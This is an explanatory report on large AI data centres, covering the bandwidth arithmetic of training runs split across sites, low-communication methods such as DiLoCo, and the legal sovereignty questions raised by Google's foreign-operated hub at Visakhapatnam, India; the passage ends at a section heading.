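A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it. The chips in a rack split individual calculations between them (tensor parallelism), and different groups of chips hold different layers of the model (pipeline parallelism). Both methods pass intermediate results between chips many times within each training step, so these chips need to be close together. A big run also uses many replicas, which are groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model and work on their own share of the data (data parallelism). Replicas need to exchange data only once per step, which makes data parallelism the easiest way to divide a run between sites.

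In synchronous training, the replicas split each batch between them, exchange their parameter updates and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. The next step begins only when this is done. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part therefore holds up the whole job while the other GPUs sit idle.

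Take a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, trained at two sites. One full set of updates is 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits (Tbit). The chips at each site first combine their own updates, so only one set has to cross the link in each direction. Over a link of 10 Tbit/s, this takes 1.6 seconds:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (10 × 10¹² bits per second) = 1.6 seconds

How much a 1.6-second exchange slows training depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov (2025), calculates this for a hypothetical 10 GW training run. It would process 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds. If the exchange starts only after the computing has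 finished, a step takes 6.4 seconds and the chips are idle for a quarter of the time. Developers can reduce this idle time by sending the updates for the model's last layers while the chips are still working on the others.

Steps can also be much shorter. The largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a gigawatt site full of H100s, running at 35% of its peak speed, would process a batch of that size for a trillion-parameter model in about 1.8 seconds. The exchange would then nearly double the length of the step. Bigger batches would allow more time for the exchange, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the update. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation of the critical batch size for a very large run.

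Links inside a site are much faster. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Fairwater data centres, where each GPU has an 800 Gbit/s connection to the rest of the site. A rack of 72 GPUs can therefore send 57.6 Tbit/s, so the same 16 Tbit would take 0.28 seconds, or a tenth of that for a replica spread over ten racks. Within a rack, each GPU connects to its neighbours at 1.8 TB/s (14.4 Tbit/s), about as fast as the whole link between sites in the example. Microsoft built the data centres on two storeys to shorten the cables.

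### What a gigawatt could train

The size of a training run is the number of chips times their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. A gigawatt of facility power can run roughly 600,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform:

600,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The second number is the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half its 8-bit speed. A run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would reach 3.2 × 10²⁷. Utilisation matters almost as much. Epoch AI has seen values from 17% to 55% in notable training runs, and that range would put the 16-bit result between 0.8 and 2.5 × 10²⁷.

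The largest training run in Epoch AI's comparison, as of October 2025, was xAI's Grok 4, at an implied 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gigawatt site could do about three times as much. Epoch AI gives only a wide range for Google's Gemini 2.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* As a check on the method, those chips would have needed 84 days at 35% utilisation, which is a plausible length for such a run.

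| Model | Estimated training compute | Time on the gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 days |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 to 28 days |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 days |

These estimates are old for this field, and newer models may well have used more compute. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on one training run for three months, when a company would normally keep many chips for research and for serving users. But a site full of Google's Ironwood TPUs, with 1.0 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, could reach 2.7 to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the same assumptions.

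A gigawatt is therefore more than enough for any training run with a published estimate in the table, but the largest runs may soon need more. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that they will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Both projections extend past trends, which limits on money or chip supply could interrupt. The largest campus in Epoch AI's ranking is due to have only 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. If training runs keep growing at this pace, developers will have to build far larger campuses or link several.

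### Several sites, one training run

Google has been dividing training runs for some time. It trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although it is unclear how many or how far apart they were. It trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four buildings, which drew 20 to 200 MW in total, but it inferred this from the model's release date and the specifications of Google's chips.

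Google's building pattern also suits training across several sites. In Epoch AI's data on individual sites, none of Google's data centres was nearly as large as the world's largest in mid-2026, even though Google owns more AI compute than anyone else. It had four sites in and around Omaha (Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln) with about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total, and three around Columbus, Ohio, with about as many. Either group, counted as a single site, would have ranked among the largest in the world. The data do not show whether Google trains models across these sites.

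Nvidia tested a much longer link in May 2025. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of the single-site speed, according to Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training*. The speed figure is Nvidia's own, reported second-hand. Epoch AI also mentions the test but doesn't give that figure.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building data centres to work together over long distances. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, and Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network that will link them to other sites. Microsoft says it uses several sites because land and power are easier to find that way. It claims that linked sites will take weeks to finish jobs that used to take months, but neither of its two announcements gives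 the bandwidth between the sites or the result of a training run across them.

Russinovich has also suggested that linked sites would need to be relatively close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. The need to lay, pay for and manage the fibre is a stronger reason for this than signal delay. Signals in fibre take about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 700 miles add less than 6 milliseconds to a training step that lasts seconds.

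Epoch AI has estimated what it would take to spread a hypothetical 10 GW training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so one set of updates would be about 1,150 Tbit. With 6,000 Tbit/s between neighbouring sites, an exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, of which only 0.024 seconds is the travel time of light. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Fibre and switches would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres, excluding chips.

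This calculation is persuasive about bandwidth, but it omits some practical difficulties that make companies prefer one campus. More links mean more points of failure, saving and scheduling the run become more complicated, and the fibre needs permits in many states. Future training methods might also need more communication than distant sites can handle. On the other hand, Epoch AI notes that requests to connect more than 200 MW to an American grid take over 55 months to process. It expects companies to secure the largest single sites they can and to divide runs only when power constraints require it, most likely at scales above 10 GW.

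Some parts of training are easier to divide between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Chips at different sites can generate these attempts separately, as they can synthetic data, the text that models write for other models to learn from. Neither requires all the chips to exchange data after every step. If these methods make up a larger share of training, as Epoch AI expects, the case for one site weakens further.

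### Exchanging updates less often

All the runs described so far need a great deal of fibre because they exchange updates at every step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps with no contact at all. Each site then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these differences, and a second optimiser turns the average into one update for everybody:

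average change = (1 ÷ number of sites) × sum of each site's (old parameters − new parameters)

new shared parameters = outer optimiser (old parameters, average change)

The outer optimiser has momentum, meaning it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This works considerably better than simply averaging the copies.

With an exchange every 500 steps, about the interval in the original version, the trillion-parameter model would need an average of 6.7 Gbit/s instead of 3.3 Tbit/s, assuming steps of 4.8 seconds. But all 16 Tbit would have to be sent at once, which would take 27 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link while the chips sat idle. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, therefore splits the model into fragments and sends them in turn while the chips keep computing.

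Even then, all sites had to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, merges them and sends the result back. The merge gives more weight to groups that processed more data, and a group that drops out can rejoin later. The experiments used 24 fragments and sent one at each step.

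| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average text score, 5-billion-parameter model | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Average vision score, same model | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Bandwidth for eight sites (simulated) | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s |
| Useful work from 1.2 million chips with frequent failures (simulated) | 58% | 88% |

The scores come from runs without simulated failures. The bandwidth saving of more than 200-fold comes from a simulation of a model with only 5 billion parameters.

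The team also ran a real test with a 12-billion-parameter model, divided among eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation, according to Google's own summary by Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. The speedup arises because a full set of updates for this model is 192 Gbit, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbit/s, while a fragment of average size takes 1.6 seconds and can travel during the next computation. But the comparison favours the new method, and the paper calls it "somewhat contrived", because a company that seriously planned a conventional run across regions would first reserve much more bandwidth.

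The savings have limits. The average vision score of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 37.6 with eight groups of chips to 33.6 with 16. Compressing the updates from 16 bits per number to 4 made almost no difference, but compressing them to 2 bits raised the model's error on unseen data by 32%. The method did slightly worse than conventional training on short runs and slightly better on long ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 another group's variation on DiLoCo did worse than conventional training.

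The main uncertainty is scale. Google compared the quality of the two methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the trillion in the worked example. Its researchers found that DiLoCo compares better as models grow, but a small loss of quality that is easy to overlook in the models they tested could be costly in a run worth billions of dollars. They also cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, so the approach does work on models larger than those Google tested.

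None of this means that volunteers with home computers will soon match the large companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Consumers can typically upload about 60 Mbit/s, at which one full exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take three days. Linking a few large company sites is a much easier problem, and it is the one that matters for Visakhapatnam. (It could also make large training runs harder for governments to track.)

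### Inference and distance

Copies of a model do not exchange updates during inference, so a thousand of them work as well in ten cities as on one campus. The size of a site therefore makes little technical difference, though its distance from the user can matter.

A fibre route from India to the eastern United States is at least about 13,000 km long. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a signal takes 0.065 seconds each way, or 0.13 seconds for the round trip. The real delay is longer because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way slows the signal. By the same calculation, the minimum round trip from Delhi is 0.014 seconds to Visakhapatnam and 0.04 seconds to Singapore.

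A delay of 0.13 seconds does not matter for most of what people do with AI today. Epoch AI points out that users of commercial models already wait seconds for the first word of an answer. The words that follow arrive in a stream, so the distance delays the answer only once. A data centre on any continent can summarise documents, generate images or work on a piece of code for ten minutes.

Some services benefit from nearby chips. In conversation, people typically leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns, so a cable delay of 0.13 seconds uses up most of that time before a voice assistant's model starts. Live translation, suggestions that appear as someone types, and games have similar limits. If an AI agent in Virginia has to query a database in India 50 times in sequence, the delays add up to at least 6.5 seconds. A machine that has to react within a few milliseconds needs its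 computer on site, and even Visakhapatnam would be too far away for most of India.

But a nearby data centre can be in another country. Singapore is close enough to India for a data centre there to provide nearly all of these services to Indian users, and for one in Visakhapatnam to serve Singapore. Where Indian law requires data to stay in the country, operators need local capacity, however short the delay to Singapore is.

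Companies have even more freedom over where to run work that can wait. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models where companies could build data centres if they sent computing jobs through fibre to places with plenty of energy, treating jobs with a limit on delay separately from those without one. In the model, this brings more than 95% of the capacity held up by grid connections online in 2030 and cuts construction costs by 44–47%. The preferred locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. Real companies also choose sites for reasons outside this optimisation, but the results suggest that India cannot count on attracting work that could run anywhere.

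### Three campuses around Visakhapatnam

Splitting the hub across three campuses should be only a small disadvantage for Google, even if it decides to train large models there. If the chips are divided in the same proportions as the electricity in the state's filings, Tarluvada would have about 267,000 of the 600,000 H100s, Rambilli 200,000 and Adavivaram 133,000. Tarluvada alone could then perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

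Linking the three campuses for one training run would take little fibre. In a ring of three sites, each link carries a third more than a full set of updates, or 21 Tbit per step for the trillion-parameter model. One pair of fibres can carry 51.2 Tbit/s with the standard equipment in Epoch AI's calculation. Two pairs would therefore carry each step's data in 0.21 seconds, about 4% of a 4.8-second step, and a standard cable contains 144 pairs. If two campuses were 100 km apart by cable, light would take half a millisecond to travel between them. The campuses may also have different generations of chips, since Google plans to open the hub in phases until 2031. This would slow a conventional run, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed two TPU generations in one run without losing quality.

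Linking the hub to Google's American sites would be harder. MAREA, a transatlantic cable that Epoch AI uses for comparison, carries 200 Tbit/s in total. With no other traffic, such a cable could move a trillion-parameter model's updates in 0.08 seconds, plus 0.065 seconds of travel time. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, each exchange would take nearly 6 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo would need only about 140 Gbit/s for the trillion-parameter model, less than a thousandth of the cable's capacity. If that method works at full scale, Google could include Visakhapatnam in a training run that spans continents.

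However, Google has announced the hub mainly as capacity for AI services, which do not need a gigawatt in one place. Ten 100 MW sites in different Indian cities could serve the same users just as well, with delays about a hundredth of a second shorter for many of them. Land, power and the new subsea cables are more likely reasons for concentrating so much capacity around one city.

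## Whose law and whose decisions govern a data centre run by a foreign company?

A data centre is subject to the law of the country where it stands and to the law of the home country of its operator, the company that runs it or sells cloud services from it. The host country has more direct power over the building, because its police can enter it and its regulators can cut off the electricity. But the operator decides what runs on the chips and who has an account, and its home government can give it orders that take effect in the building without anyone crossing a border. Measured by investment, American companies operate about half of the data centres outside the United States, and possibly three-quarters, so the home government is usually the American one.

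### Two claims on one building

International law recognises several grounds on which a state can claim authority, and two matter most for data centres. The territorial principle covers conduct within a state's borders, and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers a state's own citizens and companies, wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the nationality principle turns operators into "jurisdictional hooks", which give a government a legal basis to claim authority over something otherwise outside its reach.

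Suppose a hospital in Hyderabad keeps its records and runs a diagnostic model on Google's machines in Visakhapatnam. Indian authorities can order Google's local subsidiary to keep the records in the country or produce them in court. American authorities can order the parent company in California to produce the same records. If Indian law forbids the disclosure that American law requires, Google has to break one of them. Its choice will probably depend on the penalties and on whether the two governments reach a settlement.

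Richardson and colleagues argue that a legal claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates, and existing international agreements allow it. For example, the United States cannot send marshals into the campus at Tarluvada, and an Indian court cannot easily compel engineers in California to keep a service running.

### How much of the world's compute has an American operator

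Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far the nationality principle reaches. They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries in the second and third quarters of 2024, using an AI search tool, ordinary web searches and industry databases, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator where they could find it.

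| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but these are much larger than average. The AI column covers only projects whose announcements mentioned AI uses.

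The biggest weakness is the bottom row, which covers unidentified operators. The American share of investment would be 48% if none of them were American and 84% if all of them were. Excluding them gives 48 ÷ 64, or 75%, and the same calculation for AI projects also gives about 75%. That figure assumes that unidentified operators resemble the identified ones. I suspect fewer of them are American, since a press release for an Amazon or Microsoft project would probably name the company.

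Planned projects have the opposite effect, because many have not yet named an operator and some will choose an American one. They also add uncertainty, since they may never be built. About 12% of the projects had already run into delays, cancellations or similar trouble.

Investment is also a rough proxy for computing capacity. The budget for the Visakhapatnam hub grew without any change in its headline capacity. Costs differ between countries too, and the data may miss many Chinese projects because China publishes little about them.

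Richardson and colleagues also define an operator broadly. Their list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines. An order to Equinix could close the cage that holds a tenant's servers, but it would not give the American government the data on them. An order to a cloud provider reaches much further, because the provider runs the servers itself.

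They also estimate the American government's potential reach worldwide. They take the share of capacity inside the United States, which Synergy Research Group put at 54%, and add the American-run part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% gives 80%. However, the 54% covers hyperscale data centres of all kinds. Epoch AI more recently estimated that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, which would raise the result to 0.72 + (0.28 × 0.56), or 88%. These calculations mix different measures and dates, so the results are only rough. They suggest that most countries that use AI compute, wherever it is, use compute on which the US government has some legal claim.

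India looked less exposed than most countries in this dataset. It was one of several countries with large investments that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. But the search ended about a year before Google announced its hub, which has considerably changed India's exposure.

### Location, owner and chip vendor

Compute sovereignty is the degree to which a state can control the use of the AI compute it depends on. Governments often treat it as a matter of location. India's Data Center Policy of 2020, for example, emphasises hosting data centres in the country to protect national interests. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels: the location of the data centres, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

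They used the method of their 2023 census of cloud regions to apply the three levels to nine public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. Six are the American and Chinese companies from that census, and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Of 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI accelerators. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these were in 33 countries, 24 with hardware suited to training and nine with only chips suited to inference.

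Computing is spread more evenly among rich countries by location than by the provider's nationality. The European Union had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22. American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, The Decoder reported. Foreign companies therefore ran at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions, and at least 61 of the 87 regions run by American companies were outside the United States.

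The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the same research, reports that American companies supply over 95% of the accelerators and that only the United States and China have domestic vendors. The 95% is probably a share of regions, since the census counts regions and not chips.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI compute that is both on their territory and controlled by a domestic cloud company. They reach this conclusion partly because their census covered only nine large providers, none of them Indian, and left out smaller local ones.

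The hub at Visakhapatnam gives a different answer at each level:

| Level | Who holds it at Visakhapatnam |
|---|---|
| Location | India |
| Land | Companies that Adani Infra owns |
| Construction | AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra, mainly Indian |
| Operation of the AI systems | Google, American |
| Chip design | Google or Nvidia, both American |

I have split ownership into three rows because the land, the buildings and the AI systems have different owners. (AdaniConneX is a joint venture between the Adani Group and EdgeConneX, an American data-centre company.) The operator has far more control than the landowner, even though someone who looked only at the land records could call the hub Indian-owned. Google will manage the accounts, the software and the allocation of chips, and owning the land gives the Adani companies no say in which customers get TPUs.

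Google's local subsidiary, Raiden Infotech India, is an Indian company, so India can claim authority over it by nationality as well as by territory. The United States can exercise authority over the same operation through the parent company. India could stop the hub much more easily than it could keep it running without Google. It could stop the hub by withdrawing its permits or its power supply. If Google stopped it, India could perhaps seize the buildings and the chips, but it would still need Google's software and people who know how to run it. Restarting the hub could therefore take months, and might not work at all.

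### When a foreign government wants the data

The best-known American law affecting foreign data centres is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel providers under American control to disclose data wherever they store it, as Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* explains. Its reach depends on whether the company controls the data. Moving the hospital's records from Oregon to Visakhapatnam would bring them under Indian territorial law, but an American warrant could still reach them.

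Under the Act, American investigators need a warrant, subpoena or court order to obtain data from foreign servers, and the provider can contest it. China also has laws that oblige its companies to hand over data held abroad, so a Chinese operator would create a similar problem.

Encryption can limit the exposure. If the hospital alone holds the key to its stored records, Google can hand over only scrambled text. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a chip normally has to process readable data. Newer chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, but the customer then has to trust the company that designed the protection, and in Visakhapatnam that company would also be American.

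A CLOUD Act order concerns only data. The American government cannot use one to decide who may rent the chips or to end a customer's service, but it can do both through sanctions and export controls.

### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

A foreign cloud provider has already cut off an important company in India, Nayara Energy. Nayara runs the country's third-largest refinery, at Vadinar in Gujarat, and about 6,600 filling stations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). S&P Global puts its share of India's refining capacity at about 8%. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara.

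On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia's energy sector that also covered Nayara. Microsoft suspended its services to the company a few days later, apparently on 22 July, according to Reuters sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Employees could not access their official email or company data, although Nayara had fully paid for its licences. Nayara moved its internal communication to Rediff, an Indian email provider. It also had to cut production at the refinery, but that was because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

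Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes the second point from Nayara's statement. Nayara asked for an interim order under the Arbitration and Conciliation Act to restore the services while the dispute continued. On 28 July the judge issued notice to Microsoft, requiring it to respond. By the next hearing, on 30 July, Microsoft had restored the services. The court let Nayara withdraw its petition and left it free to return if the problem recurred, according to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site.

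Nayara later said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, WorldECR (2025) reported. Nayara did get what it wanted in practice, but the court never decided whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services, so the case sets no precedent for other Indian customers to rely on.

It is hard to tell how much the court contributed. Microsoft restored the services two days after the notice, which suggests the proceedings helped. But Microsoft also said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Union, so it may have become more confident that it could serve Nayara without breaching the sanctions.

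The pressure on Microsoft came, surprisingly, from the European Union, which was neither the host nor Microsoft's home. Microsoft is American, but it has a large European business that European regulators can penalise. A global operator is exposed to the laws of every big market it sells in, so a study of operators' nationalities, like Richardson and colleagues', understates the number of governments that can affect a data centre. Storing Nayara's data in India would not have helped, because a provider can suspend an account wherever its files are stored.

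### A model that disappeared overnight

A government can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. An American official confirmed the order to the press, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The company said the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

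Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5. The interruption had lasted about two and a half weeks.

The order applied to models and their users, so a customer in India would have lost access even if the models had been running on chips in Visakhapatnam. The chips would still have worked, and their owner could have used them for other models. An Indian company would have needed a second model it could run, ideally one whose parameters it could download and keep.

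Both cut-offs ended within three weeks, and such events are still rare. A company that uses AI to draft marketing copy can reasonably accept that risk. A refinery or a hospital may not be able to, because even a few days without its systems could do serious damage.

### Sovereign clouds

American companies have responded to such worries with products they call sovereign clouds or sovereign AI. Some only promise to store data in the customer's country. Others offer separate data centres with local staff, encryption keys that only the customer holds, or a local partner that runs the provider's software. Stanford HAI surveyed the offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies instead of ending it. A more critical article in Tech Policy Press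 calls the business "sovereignty as a service".

How much these products protect a customer depends on who controls the company that provides them. An American company that stores the data locally can still receive an American order. Local staff and a separate local subsidiary make such an order harder to carry out, but the parent company may still be able to instruct the subsidiary.

A local company that runs foreign software under its own control offers much more protection. The main European example is S3NS, which belongs to the French defence and electronics group Thales and partners with Google. In principle, an American order to Google could not force S3NS to hand over its customers' data or close their accounts. But if Google had to stop supplying updates, the service would slowly become outdated and insecure. S3NS would probably have months to find an alternative, time that Nayara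 did not have.

At Visakhapatnam the roles are nearly reversed, because the local partners do not run the computing. An arrangement like S3NS for part of the hub would give India much more control than the local partners' ownership of the land does. Neither Google nor the state has announced one.

### Europe's four levels

The European Union is trying to write such distinctions into law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, starts from the fact that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Under the proposal, public bodies would have to assess how sensitive each use of the cloud is and then buy a service with a matching level of assurance.

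| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of public-sector workloads | Could an American provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | about 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU, safeguards against foreign data access and sanctions, audits of foreign software | about 20% | Perhaps, with a ring-fenced European business |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries | about 9% | Only through a joint venture with an EU partner |
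| 4 | EU ownership without exceptions, and control over all software components | about 1% | No |

The shares are the Commission's working assumptions as Mondaq reports them, except for the 9%, which is the remainder after subtracting the other levels' shares. Staff at level 3 would generally have to be EU citizens, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. At level 4, a provider would also have to show that nobody in a third country effectively controls the design or maintenance of its software (Inside Global Tech, 2026). That would seem to rule out S3NS, because it runs on software that Google develops.

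The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, which is not yet the Parliament's position. They want common EU standards and accredited auditors because they fear the Commission's version would allow "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, and the rules would apply a year after the Act enters into force.

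Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it would probably preserve the status quo. The stricter levels apply only where an activity contributes to "the preservation of public order", and they think this threshold leaves out too much of the public sector. The Commission itself assumes that about 90% of workloads would remain open to American companies in some form, which gives their argument some support.

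The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, opposes exclusion by nationality in *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026). It argues that data-protection law, national-security exceptions and proportionate procurement rules already work better. It would prefer Europe to speed up permits, expand the grid and deepen its capital markets rather than withdraw from "the only frontier-compute stack that currently exists".

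ICLE is right that ownership rules do not build data centres, but its alternative seems weak against cut-offs. Data-protection law governs how a company handles personal data, and it would not have kept Nayara's email running. For a small set of essential services, the relevant question is who controls the provider. I think the four levels handle this better than a rule for all services would.

If India adopted the same levels, an ordinary Google cloud region in Visakhapatnam could meet the residency test of level 1. It might reach level 2 if Google separated its Indian operations sufficiently, but it could not reach level 3 without a change in control. If Indian needs resemble European ones, the hub could therefore serve most public-sector work but would be unsuitable for perhaps a tenth of it. Even at level 4, the supply-chain conditions cover software and not chips, so a fully European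 provider would still depend on American accelerators.

### Is foreign operation an acceptable price?

Most countries cannot end this dependence at a reasonable cost. Brookings (2026) therefore recommends "managed interdependence". A government would map what it depends on at each layer, from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people, and decide which dependencies it can do something about. It would then buy from several suppliers and partners and insist on technical standards that let customers switch suppliers. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise describes sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence.

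Diversification helps only if the suppliers do not share the same weakness. An Indian bank that splits its systems between Google and Microsoft is better protected against a technical failure at either company, but has little protection against an American order, which could bind both. To guard against such an order, it needs a provider under Indian control, even if that provider is smaller, more expensive and runs only the essential systems. Rediff was roughly this kind of provider for Nayara, although Nayara had to arrange the service during the crisis.

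Some argue for going further and accepting foreign operation in order to gain capacity. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a working, high-performance data centre may be worth the exposure to foreign claims, and that governments should look honestly at how often their own projects fail. In their data, 30% of projects in Malaysia and 25% in France met setbacks, compared with 10% in India. These figures do not separate foreign-run projects from domestic ones, so they cannot show that foreign operators are more reliable. India's low figure also makes the argument a little weaker there.

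A better argument for accepting foreign operators is that countries without local data centres import cloud services anyway. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud-computing exports, according to the World Bank. An Indian company that rents Google's chips in Oregon already depends on an American operator, and India has no territorial authority over the building. If the company rents Google's chips in Visakhapatnam instead, American legal authority is as strong as before, but India gains authority of its own. Hosting therefore improves India's legal position compared with importing the service, but not compared with using a capable Indian operator. That alternative depends on whether an Indian operator could raise the money and buy the chips for a site of that size.

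India's government seems to have accepted the bargain. Its 2026 budget gave foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047 if they use data centres in India, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Can Andhra Provide Millions Of Gallons A Day*. The bargain looks sensible for ordinary commercial use, where a foreign-run site is better than none and a short interruption is tolerable. It is harder to defend for the few systems that must run without interruption, unless India also pays for an alternative under domestic control.

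India may not be able to get better terms from Google later. A foreign investor in a mine or a port usually loses bargaining power once it has spent the money, because it cannot take the asset away. Google will lose less of its bargaining power, because it can decide every few years whether to replace the servers. If India wants notice before a suspension, guaranteed export of customers' data or a locally controlled section of the hub, it should probably ask while it still has land, permits and tax breaks to offer.

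## What can governments require of large AI data centres?

Governments can require the operator of a large AI data centre to report its capacity, identify its customers, admit inspectors and accept conditions in return for land, power or tax relief. The United States can also restrict exports of the chips these centres use, because American companies design most of them. Its latest export rule is probably the furthest-reaching measure in force. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than a modest amount of compute to Chinese companies. India's known conditions on the Visakhapatnam hub cover land, power, the environment and money, but not what Google may compute there.

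### Why regulators look at chips

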